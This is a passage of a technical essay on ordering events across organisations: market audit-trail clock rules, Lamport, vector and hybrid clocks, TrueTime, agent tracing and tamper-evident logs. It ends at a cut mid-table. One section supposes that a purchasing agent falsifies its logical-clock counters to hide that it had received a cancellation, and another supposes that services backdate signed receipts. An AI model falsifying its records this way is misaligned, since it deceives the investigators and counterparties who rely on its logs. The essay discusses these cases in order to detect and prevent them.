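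The advantage applies only among parties that share the clock. One connection covers Cboe's affiliated exchanges, but comparing their timestamps with a rival exchange's still depends on how far each clock is from official time. If Cboe's clock were wrong, its subscribers' clocks would be wrong too, and their logs would still agree with each other. The service is also voluntary, and Cboe expects most subscribers to be firms whose trading depends on speed. The brokers with the least accurate clocks have little reason to buy it.

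### The 2026 cost cuts and the proposed Rule 17a-26

The CAT has cost much more than its planners expected. The 2016 estimate was $55.8 million a year, but the budget was over $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), which summarises the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued on 27 March, approved further savings.

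Some of the cost cuts of 2025 and 2026 reduced interim linkage, the provisional joining of reports before firms have finished correcting their errors. A supervisor trying to reconstruct events in the first days after a crash may therefore have to wait for the final links or work out some of them herself. In January 2026 the SEC also allowed the CAT to stop holding names, addresses and other personal details. According to PolicyRisk, the database can still give a customer's trades a common identifier, and regulators can attach a name to it once they get the account details elsewhere.

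On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the system. It would repeal Rule 613 and adopt a new Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges and brokers would send the SEC, or a body it designates, substantially the same information they report now. Congress would fund the SEC's costs. The proposal is open for comment until 25 January 2027.

The limits on brokers' clock error would stay the same. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists limits of 50 ms for most business clocks and one second for clocks used only for manual events and allocation reports. It also lists a clock check before the market opens and further checks during the day. Firms would have to keep their synchronisation logs for at least three years, compared with five under FINRA's rule. If an investigation started four years after a trade, the logs showing that a clock was more accurate than the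 rule required could be gone.

It is less clear what would change for exchanges. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would extend "certain clock synchronization requirements" to them for the first time, but the article doesn't specify which. Exchanges already have to synchronise their clocks under the joint plan, so that duty wouldn't be new, and the 2016 version of the plan also required them to keep synchronisation logs. The change may partly be that the duty would come from an SEC rule instead of a plan that the exchanges wrote. The proposal may also extend to exchanges the checks before opening and during the day that the existing FINRA rule imposes on brokers.

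It matters more whether the exchanges' 100 µs bound would survive. The bound comes from the plan, which the SEC expects the exchanges to ask to have repealed once Rule 613 is gone. Legis1 mentions no separate bound for exchanges. If the final rule held them only to 50 ms, the sum of the bounds for two exchanges would rise from 200 µs to 100 ms. The exchanges would probably keep their accurate clocks for commercial reasons, but a supervisor could no longer cite a legal bound of 100 µs and would have to prove each clock's accuracy from its logs.

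The SEC expects the existing linkage procedures to continue, but it would replace the current compliance thresholds for errors. Each reporting firm would instead have to correct its data, have written correction policies, and review those policies at least once a year. A link between two firms needs a correct report from both, so a broker could follow its policy fully and still have an order disappear from the record because the next firm reports the wrong identifier.

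## Logical clocks: order without trusting the time of day

The CAT's daisy chain orders events by matching identifiers, even when the firms' clocks are badly wrong. Logical clocks apply the same principle more generally. Each party keeps a counter and attaches its value to every message, so the numbers in the logs follow the order of sending and receipt without measuring time. According to Sharma and colleagues, more accurate clocks can't replace logical clocks, because linked events can still be closer together than the remaining clock error.

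### Happened-before and concurrent events

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered a system of *processes*, each of which does one thing after another and communicates with the others by messages. In the cancelled order, the processes are A, B and T. Lamport left clocks out of his definition of order because no real clock is perfectly accurate. Event x *happened before* event y, written x → y, only if at least one of these conditions holds:

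1. x and y took place in the same process, and x came first.
2. x is the sending of a message, and y is the receipt of that message.
3. Some event z lies between them, so that x → z and z → y.

Two different events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. They may be hours apart, as long as no chain of messages leads from one to the other.

Lamport's definition of "happened before" resembles the one in special relativity, where one event precedes another if a signal could have travelled between them. Lamport counts only the messages that processes actually sent, because he wanted people to judge a system by what happened in it. This suits an investigator, who has records of actual messages, not possible ones.

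Unless stated otherwise, this section assumes that B sent its call to the tool (b2) before it received the cancellation (b3). On that assumption, happened-before orders 15 of the 21 pairs of events. The other six pairs are concurrent: a2 (A sends the cancellation) with each of b1, b2, t1 and t2, and b3 with each of t1 and t2.

*Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations* (Schwarz and Mattern, 1994) points out that two events that are both concurrent with a third need not be concurrent with each other. For example, the cancellation a2 is concurrent with both b1 and b2, yet b1 happened before b2. An investigator therefore can't treat concurrent events as a group that took place at about the same time.

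Schwarz and Mattern prefer the term "causality relation" to "happened before", because the relation doesn't depend on time. For example, T queued B's call (t1) at 10:00:00.850 and A sent the cancellation at 10:00:00.950. The 100 ms gap is larger than the two clock bounds combined (51 ms), so t1 must have come first in real time. The two events are still concurrent in Lamport's sense, because no message connects them.

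The result also depends on where a computer records a message as received. Lamport notes that a computer may process messages in a different order from the one in which they arrive. If the cancellation was waiting in a buffer when B made its call, B's network card received it before the call, but B's agent received it afterwards.

### Lamport's counters

In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a single counter, which starts at zero. A simple version has three rules:

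1. At each event, the process adds 1 to its counter and records the result as the event's number.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches the number of the sending event.
3. When it receives a message, it first raises its counter to the attached number if that is higher, and then adds 1.

If A, B and T had followed these rules, their logs would contain the following numbers.

| Event | Calculation | Lamport number |
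|---|---|---|
| a1: A sends the order request | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| a2: A sends the cancellation | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| b1: B receives the order request | larger of 0 and 1, plus 1 | 2 |
| b2: B sends its call to the tool | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| b3: B receives the cancellation | larger of 3 and 2, plus 1 | 4 |
| t1: T queues the call | larger of 0 and 3, plus 1 | 4 |
| t2: T executes the order | 4 + 1 | 5 |

The rules guarantee that if x → y, then x has a smaller number than y. Sorting by Lamport number therefore always lists a message's sending before its receipt, regardless of what the clocks read or how long the message waited. Sorting by timestamp reversed that order twice.

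But a smaller number doesn't prove an earlier event. The cancellation a2 has number 2 and t1 has number 4, although t1 came first in real time. t1's number is higher because T's counter had advanced to keep up with a chain of messages through A and B, while A had recorded only two events. The more events a party records, the faster its numbers rise.

Lamport shows that no other way of assigning single numbers would solve this. If a smaller number always meant that one event happened before the other, any two concurrent events would need the same number. Since a2 is concurrent with both b1 and b2, all three would have to share one number. But b1 happened before b2, so b1's number has to be smaller.

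If x's number is equal to or larger than y's, an investigator can conclude that x did not happen before y. Events b3 and t1 both have the number 4, so they must be concurrent.

Lamport turns the numbers into a total order by ranking the processes arbitrarily and using the rank to break ties. Events b3 and t1 are tied, so b3 comes first only if B ranks above T. He wanted machines that share a resource to agree on which one gets it next, and any order works for that if it respects happened-before and every machine uses it. But as with a list sorted by timestamp, an investigator can't tell which positions are arbitrary.

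Lamport also explains why a central coordinator can't handle requests in the order they arrive. Suppose one process sends a request to the coordinator and then a message to a second process, which reacts by sending its own request. The second request may reach the coordinator first. A central log store that numbers entries on arrival has the same weakness. If the processes attach Lamport numbers to their messages, the first request has the smaller number, and the reader can restore the order.

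### Vector clocks: one counter per party

A *vector clock* replaces the single number with a list that has one counter for each party. Fidge, in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, described the method in 1988, and Friedemann Mattern published an equivalent one in 1989. According to Schwarz and Mattern, several researchers invented it separately, and people who worked on distributed databases had used similar vectors in the early 1980s. They give these rules:

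1. Each party starts with a list of zeros.
2. At each event, the party adds 1 to its own entry.
3. When it sends a message, it attaches the whole list.
4. When it receives a message, it adds 1 to its own entry and then raises every entry that is lower than the corresponding entry in the attached list.

The vectors for the cancelled order, with the entries in the order A, B, T, are as follows.

| Event | Vector |
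|---|---|
| a1: A sends the order request | (1, 0, 0) |
| a2: A sends the cancellation | (2, 0, 0) |
| b1: B receives the order request | (1, 1, 0) |
| b2: B sends its call to the tool | (1, 2, 0) |
| b3: B receives the cancellation | (2, 3, 0) |
| t1: T queues the call | (1, 2, 1) |
| t2: T executes the order | (1, 2, 2) |

The investigator compares two events' vectors entry by entry. Event x happened before y if none of x's entries is larger than y's and at least one is smaller. If each vector has an entry that is larger than the other's, the events are concurrent.

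By this test, b2 with (1, 2, 0) happened before b3 with (2, 3, 0). The execution t2 and the receipt b3 are concurrent, because T's entry is larger in (1, 2, 2) and B's entry is larger in (2, 3, 0). Events a2 and t1 are also concurrent, even though a2's lower Lamport number made it look earlier.

Fidge uses a quicker test that compares only one entry from each vector. Under the rules above, if x took place at party P, x happened before a different event y exactly when x's entry for P is no larger than y's. For example, A's entry is 2 in a2's vector and 1 in t1's, so a2 did not happen before t1.

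All parties have to use the same version of the rules. In Fidge's original version, a party that receives a message normally sets the sender's entry one higher than the attached value. His test allows for this by requiring x's entry to be strictly smaller. If B alone had used his version, its vector for b1 would be (2, 1, 0), and the entry-by-entry test would wrongly show that A's cancellation happened before B received the original request.

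One counter per party is enough because each party's events form a sequence. Schwarz and Mattern start from an event's *causal history*, the set of the event itself and everything that happened before it. For b3 this is a1, a2, b1, b2 and b3. If a history contains B's third event, it must also contain B's first and second, so the events can be counted for each party instead of listed. For b3 the counts are two from A, three from B and none from T, which is the vector (2, 3, 0).

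Charron-Bost (1990), in *Concerning the size of clocks*, proved that a vector clock needs at least one counter per process to identify concurrent events reliably if nothing is known about the system except its number of processes.

In the dispute over the cancelled order, vectors would have been valuable because they also leave evidence in other parties' logs. If B had received the cancellation before making its call, the vectors would be (2, 2, 0) for b3, (2, 3, 0) for b2 and (2, 3, 1) for t1. The first entry in T's record of the call would be 2, not 1. An investigator could therefore tell from T's log alone, without an accurate clock, whether B already had the cancellation when it made the call, provided that B's software attached truthful counts.

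### Hybrid logical clocks

A Lamport number or a vector doesn't show the time of day, so an investigator can't compare "event 3" with a contractual deadline or a telephone bill. *Logical Physical Clocks* (Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues, 2014) describes *hybrid logical clocks*, which combine a clock reading with a counter.

Kulkarni and colleagues first consider a simpler scheme in which each party stamps an event with its clock reading or with one more than the highest stamp it has seen, whichever is larger. This respects happened-before, but if three machines pass messages in a circle fast enough, each hop adds 1 and the stamps run further and further ahead of real time. They therefore split the stamp into two parts, l and c. The first, l, is the highest clock reading the party has seen, either on its own clock or in a message, and c is a counter that separates events with the same l.

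When a party sends a message or records an internal event, it takes these steps:

1. It compares its previous l with its own clock and sets l to the larger value.
2. If l has not changed, it adds 1 to c. If l has changed, it resets c to 0.
3. It records the pair (l, c) and attaches it to the message, if there is one.

On receiving a message, the party sets l to the largest of its previous l, the message's l and its own clock reading. The new c depends on where that largest value came from:

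| Source of the largest value | New c |
|---|---|
| Both the previous l and the message's l | larger of the two c values, plus 1 |
| The previous l, but not the message's | own c, plus 1 |
| The message's l, but not the previous one | message's c, plus 1 |
| Only the party's own clock | 0 |

The reader sorts the stamps by l and uses c to break ties. If x → y, x has the smaller stamp, but as with Lamport's numbers, a smaller stamp doesn't prove that x → y.

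Suppose B's clock was fast and read 10:00:01.140 when B sent its call. The table gives times in seconds after 10:00:00.

| Event | Party's own clock | l | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2: B sends the call | 1.140 | 1.140 | 0 |
| t1: T queues the call | 0.850 | 1.140 | 1 |
| t2: T executes the order | 3.400 | 3.400 | 0 |

T's clock read 0.850, but the message pushed T's stamp forward to 1.140. The counter correctly puts t1 after b2. For the next 290 ms, T would give every event it recorded, including those for other customers, l = 1.140 and increase only c, unless it received a message with a higher l. Once T's clock passed 1.140, l would follow it again and c would return to 0.

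This correction can put other events in the wrong order. A's stamp for the cancellation would be (0.950, 0), so sorting by hybrid stamp puts the cancellation before T queued the call, although T's plain clock reading had this pair in the right order. A log that uses hybrid clocks should therefore also keep the party's own clock reading for each event. Otherwise, one party's fast clock can corrupt another's accurate timestamps.

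With both values in the log, the investigator can also detect clock errors. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that l is never behind the party's own clock, or ahead of it by more than the largest skew between any two clocks. When l is ahead, its value must have come from an earlier event elsewhere. B's and T's stated bounds allow a skew of up to 101 ms, so the investigator could tell at once from T's stamp that one of the clocks was outside its bound.

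T could also react while the system was running. When a message would push l too far ahead, Kulkarni and colleagues recommend that the party ignore it, log the offending values and alert an administrator. They set the limit well above the normal skew, up to several seconds in some applications, so that ordinary clock errors don't exceed it. With a limit of 200 ms, T would have ignored B's call, and nobody would have placed the order.

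Hybrid clocks read the computer's clock but never adjust it. Lamport's paper also included a method for real clocks, in which a process moved its clock forward when it received a message with a later time. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid adjusting clocks this way because clocks that follow one another can agree closely while drifting together away from the correct time.

In their tests, Amazon servers sent one another messages continuously. Even with eight servers whose clocks were 9 ms off on average, c never rose above 9, but l was at one point 107.9 ms ahead of a server's own clock. In a second test, with servers in Ireland, Tokyo and two parts of the United States, l was never more than about 0.02 ms ahead. Messages between continents take longer to arrive than the clock error, so the receiver's clock had nearly always passed the attached value by the time a message arrived. Between organisations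 that communicate over long distances and have good clocks, a hybrid stamp will therefore usually be an ordinary timestamp with c at zero.

The stamp can fit into the 64 bits of an NTP timestamp, with 48 bits for l and 16 for c. This gives l a resolution of about 15 µs, which is finer than most logs need but too coarse for the EU's fastest traders, who must record times to 0.1 µs.

### TrueTime: waiting until the order is certain

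Google took another approach for Spanner, a database that keeps copies of its data in many data centres. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes TrueTime, a service that gives programs an uncertainty interval for the current time, as ClockBound does on Amazon's servers. Programs can also use TrueTime to check whether a particular moment has definitely passed.

The clock bound at that instant, written ε, is half the width of the interval. In 2012 it typically rose from 1 to 7 ms over 30 seconds, then fell back when the machine consulted the time servers. TrueTime allowed 1 ms for communication delay and 200 µs per second for drift, which adds up to 6 ms in 30 seconds. Google removed machines whose drift exceeded that allowance, which is more than fifty times the rate error of the slower clock in Amazon's sample readings. The time servers used both satellite receivers and atomic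 clocks, because the two fail in different ways.

Spanner groups changes to the data into transactions, and it applies two rules to each one that writes data:

1. When the request to commit the transaction arrives, the responsible server chooses a timestamp s that is no earlier than the latest possible current time.
2. Nobody can see the changes until s has definitely passed. Corbett and colleagues call this *commit wait*.

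Suppose the server's clock reads noon and ε is 4 ms. The true time is within 4 ms of noon, so the server chooses the latest possible time, s = 12:00:00.004. It then waits until the earliest possible time is later than s, which happens when its clock reads just over 12:00:00.008. The wait is 8 ms, or 2ε.

The two rules guarantee that a transaction that starts after another has committed gets a later timestamp. Because of the wait, the first transaction's timestamp is earlier than the moment it committed. The second transaction started after that moment, so its request also reached its server after that moment, and the server chose a timestamp no earlier than the request's arrival. If two transactions overlapped, their timestamps don't show which committed first.

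Commit wait slowed Spanner little because the server can usually wait while the copies communicate. In a test, the wait took about 5 ms and the communication about 9 ms. With the 20 µs error bound that Amazon now reports for its best clocks, the wait would be about 40 µs. B, with its declared bound of 100 ms, would have to wait about 200 ms. That might be acceptable before placing an order, but not for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row.

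TrueTime's guarantee fails if a clock is further from true time than the error bound ε, because the server then stops waiting too soon. A logical clock doesn't rely on the time of day, but its guarantee covers only events connected by a chain of recorded messages.

### Phone calls, shared documents and fires

People and machines also influence one another in ways that no logical clock records. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a second computer. The second request can get the smaller number because the call didn't carry a counter. With vector clocks, the two requests would appear concurrent, which is less misleading, but the investigator would still miss the connection.

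In one of Lamport's two remedies, the first person tells the friend the number of the first request, and the friend tells the second computer to assign a higher number to the second request. This works as long as both people remember to do it.

His other remedy is to use real clocks that are accurate enough. Let ε now be the largest difference between any two clocks, κ the largest error in their rates, and μ a time shorter than the fastest communication between two processes by any route. The clocks will never reverse the order of two events linked by such communication if

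ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

Since κ is tiny (Lamport gives about one millionth for a crystal clock), the clocks must in practice differ by no more than the time the fastest route takes. Sharma and colleagues' condition for safe timestamps has the same form. A telephone conversation takes several seconds, so clocks within half a second of each other will put the two requests in the right order. Spanner's waiting rule serves the same purpose, because it applies to any two transactions that don't overlap, even if only a phone call connects them.

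Some unrecorded channels are much faster. *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) gives an example in which two programs control production in a factory and share a database. One receives an instruction to start processing a batch, and the other an instruction to stop. Each updates the database and then announces the result. The database processes "start" before "stop", but the announcements can reach the other machines in reverse order, because the messaging system has no record that the two are connected. The same can happen when two parts of one program share memory, so even one agent's events may not form the single sequence that Lamport's definition assumes.

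Cheriton and Skeen's solution is to give the shared record a version number and include it in each announcement. An investigator can use version numbers in the same way. Suppose the buyer had marked the order as cancelled in a spreadsheet shared with the supplier, and B had read the spreadsheet before calling the tool. If the buyer's log shows that it wrote version 7, and B's log shows that it read version 7 or later, the investigator can add a link from the write to the read and treat it like a message edge.

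Version numbers don't help when the channel is part of the physical world. In another of Cheriton and Skeen's examples, a furnace controller reports a fire, a separate monitor reports that the fire is out, and the controller then reports a second fire. A third program receives "fire out" last and wrongly concludes that there is no fire. A fire has no version number, so the sensors need good clocks. Cheriton and Skeen argue that physical processes are usually so much slower than computers that this causes few problems in practice.

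### The size of a vector

A vector grows with the number of parties. At eight bytes per counter, it would add 24 bytes to every message for three parties and 80 kilobytes for 10,000. Charron-Bost proved that no smaller vector works for every system.

The simplest way to shorten the list is to leave out the zeros. Fidge suggests adding an entry only when a party first hears from another, directly or indirectly, and treating missing entries as zero. This also lets new parties join at any time. But a tool that serves thousands of customers would soon have an entry for each of them, and would send the whole list with its replies.

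*Plausible clocks* (Torres-Rojas and Ahamad, 1999) proposes clocks whose size doesn't depend on the number of parties. They never reverse two events ordered by happened-before, but they show some concurrent events as ordered. This false ordering may be acceptable in a program that has to keep its data consistent, but in an investigation it could make B appear to have known about the cancellation when it didn't.

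The parties often don't need to send vectors, because an investigator can calculate them afterwards. Schwarz and Mattern's method requires a record of each party's events in sequence and a way to match each receipt with its sending. A message identifier and a sequence number in each log entry are enough, and they stay the same size however many parties take part. But the investigator needs the logs of all the parties along a chain of messages, whereas a vector sent with a message is already in the receiver's log.

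### Recording that has to start before the incident

Nobody can add counters to a log after the incident. In the cancelled order, B's entries have no sequence numbers, so the investigator can calculate definite vectors only for a1, a2 and b1. Each of b2, b3, t1 and t2 has two possible vectors, depending on which of B's two disputed events came first. She can't use the vectors to settle the dispute, because she needs to know which event came first to calculate them.

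Gaps also arise when only some parties use logical clocks. If A sends a message to an intermediary that doesn't pass on counters, and the intermediary then contacts B, the events at A and B will appear concurrent even though a chain of messages connects them. These gaps hide some of the order but don't create a false one. In a system with gaps, "concurrent" therefore means only that no recorded chain connects the events.

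The parties don't have to predict which moment an investigator will want to examine. *Retrospective Lightweight Distributed Snapshots Using Loosely Synchronized Clocks* (Charapko, Ailijiang and colleagues) describes Retroscope, a system that reconstructs the state of several machines at a past moment by aligning their logs using NTP-synchronised clocks and logical-clock information. The software must already be recording that information when the incident happens, which is easier to arrange if recording is part of the protocol. In *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents of different owners record evidence with a Lamport-style clock and a counter for each author.

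### Possible influence and actual influence

If x → y, x could have influenced y but may not have. B received the order request before it called the tool, and the request is the natural explanation for the call, but the vectors would be the same if B had ignored the request and ordered the goods because a timer triggered a restock. Cheriton and Skeen call such accidental links "false causality". They were criticising systems that hold messages back until all earlier ones have arrived, where a false link delays messages needlessly. In a log, a false link can lead an investigator to blame the wrong event.

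One remedy is for the application to declare which events depend on which others. Kulkarni and colleagues describe Kronos, a service that records important events and these dependencies in a graph. The graph contains only the declared links, but searching it takes more work than comparing two timestamps. If the programmers overlooked a way in which one event can affect another, the link will be missing.

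Vectors are stronger evidence that one event didn't influence another than that it did. If T's record of the call has the vector (1, 2, 1), B had heard of only one event at A when it made the call, so the cancellation can't have influenced the call through any recorded message. The supplier could use this to answer the accusation that B ignored the cancellation. The vector (2, 3, 1) would be of limited help to the buyer, because it would prove that B had received the cancellation but not that B's agent had taken it into account.

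## Recording order among AI agents of different organisations

Vectors would have left evidence in T's log of what information B had, but only if all three parties' software had attached them to its messages. Agent software more commonly attaches the identifiers used in *distributed tracing*, a simpler method that follows a request from one program to the next.

### What a trace records

A trace consists of *spans*, each covering one piece of work, such as handling a request. When one program calls another, it passes the identifier of its current span and a trace identifier that stays the same for the whole request. The called program starts its own span and records the caller's span as its parent. The W3C Trace Context standard puts both identifiers in a header that software from different makers can read.

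Each parent link contains a message edge, because the caller must have sent the call before the other program could start work on it. If A, B and T had all taken part in one trace, the links would lead from A's order request to B's handling of it, and from there to B's call and T's work. B's handling of the cancellation would have a different parent, the span in which A sent it. B's call and its receipt of the cancellation would therefore be on separate branches, and the links wouldn't show which came first, because they only order events along a single branch.

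OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still has "Development" status, defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, separate conventions cover passing trace identifiers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

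The formats change often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive versions. One change split the span for invoking an agent into a caller's span and an internal span, so two organisations on different versions may record the same invocation differently. Greptime also explains that recording every chat message as a separate event proved impractical because long conversations produced too many events to search. A list of messages inside one span preserves their order, but does not have to include a time for each message.

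The order is easily lost at the boundary between organisations. If B's software ignores the incoming header, its spans begin a new trace with no link to A's. A gateway at the edge of B's network may also restart the trace deliberately, which the W3C standard allows. The link then survives only if the gateway logs both the old and new identifiers. Many systems store only a sample of their traces. If three organisations each keep 1% and choose independently, all three parts will be kept for only one request in a million on average.

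Some designs keep the two sides' records separate and link them. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a local "bridge" represents another organisation's agent. The bridge signs local records, links them to task identifiers from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, and adds a final record when the remote agent answers. The local log shows that the remote work took place between the request and the answer, but the order of events within that work is in the other organisation's records.

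Sharma and Shah point out that even an unbroken trace may not show which actions an agent took under a particular delegation of authority. They want each call to carry the delegation's identifier and the original objective.

EU law requires logs for some AI systems but sets few requirements for recording time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner note in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) that Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. For certain biometric identification systems, the article also requires the start and end time of each use. It does not specify how accurate the clock or how fine the timestamps must be, so a provider could comply with whole-second timestamps from a clock that is several seconds wrong. An ordinary purchasing agent like B would probably not count as high-risk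 in any case.

### Logical clocks and uncertainty intervals in agent protocols

AEP, Wang and colleagues' protocol for agents with different owners, uses a Lamport-style clock as its main time base. Each signed record contains its author's logical clock and sequence number, along with the hashes (digital fingerprints) of earlier records. AEP uses physical time only for network deadlines, such as deciding that a request has gone unanswered for too long. Its record format has no separate field for the time of day, so an investigator comparing a record with a contractual deadline has to look for a time elsewhere.

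After a crash, an AEP agent sets its logical clock to at least the highest value in its stored records. If that value is 57, its next record gets 58 or more. If the clock restarted from zero, the agent's new records would look older than the ones it wrote before the crash.

This protection depends on when the software saves each record. Suppose an agent sends a record with sequence number 12 and crashes before saving it. After restarting, it may give number 12 to a different record. AEP treats two different records with the same author and number as proof of misbehaviour and can blacklist the author, so an honest agent could be mistaken for a dishonest one. Saving each record before sending it would avoid the problem.

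Wang and colleagues tested AEP on simulated networks of 4, 16 and 64 ordinary agents, with delays, lost messages and agents that left and rejoined. They measured the quality of the work, leaks of private data and the success of malicious messages. They also removed parts of the protocol one at a time, except the part that keeps the records, because everything else depends on it. The results therefore don't show how well AEP reconstructs an order of events. To save space, AEP can delete old records once a group of validators has signed a summary. The summary may preserve the resulting state but not the full sequence that led to it.

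Sharma and Shah's Agent Operating System, an architecture proposal with no experimental results, orders two events by physical time if their uncertainty intervals don't overlap and uses causal links if they do. This works if every clock stays within its bound. Suppose P's clock is within 1 ms of UTC and logs the sending of a message at 12:00:00.200, while Q's is supposedly within 10 ms and logs its receipt at 12:00:00.150. The intervals don't overlap, so the rule, applied literally, puts the receipt before the sending. An investigator should check the causal links even where the intervals seem to settle the order, because a contradiction reveals a faulty clock or a misleading recording point.

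*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses vector clocks to check conditions while the agents are working. Every message carries a vector and the latest known values from the other agents, so the software can check what information has reached an agent before letting it act. With this check, B's operator could have blocked any tool call for an order once its cancellation had reached B. The check would not have stopped a call that B made while the cancellation was in transit.

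*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) instead avoids the uncertainty by setting rules for the order of events in a single timeline of agents' purchases. Each organisation collects its events in batches, each covering 60 seconds by default, and publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain. The timeline follows the order of the batches on the blockchain, with events in each batch sorted by transaction identifier, then timestamp, then event type.

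Anyone with the same records will get the same timeline, but its order may be wrong. If one transaction's identifier sorts before another's, all its events in the batch come first, even those that happened 50 seconds after the other's. Srivastava writes that clock errors don't affect the global order, yet the timestamps decide the order within each transaction. If A, B and T had put their seven entries in one batch under one identifier, B would again appear to receive the order request before A sent it. If each had published its own batch, all of one party's events would come before all of another's.

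### What tamper evidence proves

Several of these proposals use *hashes*, short fingerprints calculated from a record's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many records in pairs until a single hash, the root, represents them all. An organisation can *anchor* the records by publishing the root somewhere it can't change later, such as a public blockchain.

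Suppose B's operator anchors its log on Monday and learns of the buyer's complaint on Tuesday. If it then swaps the entries for the tool call and the cancellation, the altered log will no longer match the anchored root. But if B's software recorded the two events in the wrong order on Monday, the log will still match. Tamper evidence can show that a record hasn't changed since it was anchored, but not that the record was correct.

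An anchor therefore shows only that a record existed by a certain time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that the anchor doesn't show exactly when the event happened or what caused it. The order of anchors can also depend on transaction fees, batching and network delays. If T pays for immediate anchoring and B waits to fill a batch, T's record of executing the call may be anchored before B's record of sending it.

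Brömme proposes an "evidence controller" that numbers the events and links them by hash before anchoring them. He describes the architecture but does not evaluate it experimentally. A controller that numbers events as they arrive would have the same weakness as a central log store.

A record can also have an earliest possible time. If it includes a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the newest block on a blockchain, the agent must have made the record after that value appeared. An anchor sets the latest possible time, so the two together give a range for when the agent made the record. But an agent can write a new record about an old event, so the earliest time applies only to the record, not to the event.

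Hashes can prove the order of records in different organisations' logs. In the Agent Flight Recorder, a delegated action's record contains the hash of the requesting agent's record, so the requesting agent's record must have existed first. Within each log, a counter numbers the events. When an agent runs several tools at once, the recorder writes the entries one after another, and an optional tag can mark them as a concurrent group. Without the tag, a reader could mistake the order of writing for the order of the actions.

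Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on artificial logs of up to 10,000 events. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event. They then tampered with the logs at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those of the last record because no later record contained its hash. With Merkle trees added, the recorder caught them all. Only anchoring exposed an operator who kept two internally consistent versions of the log to show to different people.

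Records were anchored once every 100 events, so at one event per second a record could wait up to 100 seconds to be anchored. All seven events of the cancelled order fell within four seconds, so the anchors would have been far too infrequent to establish their sequence. The recorder also can't detect an event that never reached it.

### False timestamps, counters and times of receipt

An agent's operator usually also controls its log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes signed records of tool calls, each with a timestamp in milliseconds and a duration. The software that runs the agent signs them with a secret key, so the language model can't invent a tool call, but the operator can because they hold the key. The signature in the published format covers the timestamp but not the duration, so somebody without the key could change the duration unnoticed.

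*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and submits it to a public log. B would sign a receipt containing a hash of A's cancellation message, so B could not later deny having received the message.

B could still put a false time in the receipt. Figuera points out that a dishonest service can backdate its own timestamp but not the time when the public log added the entry. He uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service's key was revoked. For ordering, the log's time again gives only the latest time the event could have happened. Figuera recommends that services submit receipts in the background so that agents don't have to wait, and a busy or dishonest service may submit one long after the event.

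A receipt also has only one standard time field. The service normally writes the receipt after acting, so T's receipt for B's call would not separate the 2.55 seconds in the queue from the execution unless T added its own fields. To filter out copies, Sello treats receipts as one event if they come from the same service and token, fall within the same second and have the same type, input and output. Two separate calls with identical details would therefore count as one if they fell within the same second.

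An agent can also falsify its counters. Suppose B received the cancellation before calling the tool. Its honest vectors, in the order A, B, T, would be (2, 2, 0) for the receipt and (2, 3, 0) for the call. To hide what it knew, B could go back to its earlier vector, (1, 1, 0), and send the call with (1, 2, 0), then record the receipt as (2, 3, 0). An honest B that called the tool first would produce the same values, so comparing the vectors can't expose the lie.

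Sun, Tao and colleagues (2024) give similar examples in *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks*. Having each party sign its own counter doesn't prevent such cases, because a dishonest party can combine one party's newest signed counter with another's older one. Their system, Chrono, attaches to each clock value a proof that it resulted from valid updates. A group of validators, a computer with trusted hardware or a cryptographic calculation can produce the proof.

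Chrono's design includes two relevant checks. The first confirms that a party updated the counters correctly from valid earlier values. One honest validator is enough to catch a wrong update, so a proof needs one more signature than the number of validators that might be dishonest. The second check stops a party from going back to an old counter, as B did above. For this check, the validators must store the highest value they approved, and any two groups that sign must share an honest member. With four validators, one of them possibly dishonest, the first check needs two signatures and the second needs three.

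Sun and colleagues built the update check but left the one against reuse for later work. They tested Chrono across five regions of Amazon's cloud, with programs taking turns to use a shared resource. When only one program was requesting the resource, Chrono added less than 1% to the waiting time with validators and 38% with trusted hardware. A system that put all messages in a single total order took 4.3 times as long as the unprotected version. The cryptographic calculation took more than a second per proof, which is too long for most tool calls.

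Neither check can establish when B received the cancellation. The rules have to allow clock updates that include no incoming message, since a party also has internal events. B could receive the cancellation, call the tool and only then add the cancellation to its clock, and every proof would still be valid.

A signed acknowledgement would narrow this gap. If B confirmed the cancellation on arrival and included its own counter value, reusing that number later for the tool call would leave two conflicting signed records. A could also use its own clock to bound the time of receipt, because B must have received the cancellation after A sent it and before A got the acknowledgement. B could delay the acknowledgement, but A would notice at once and could contact the supplier while the order was still in the queue.

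The table compares how the proposals establish order and what their developers measured.

| Proposal | Basis of the order | Test | Main result |
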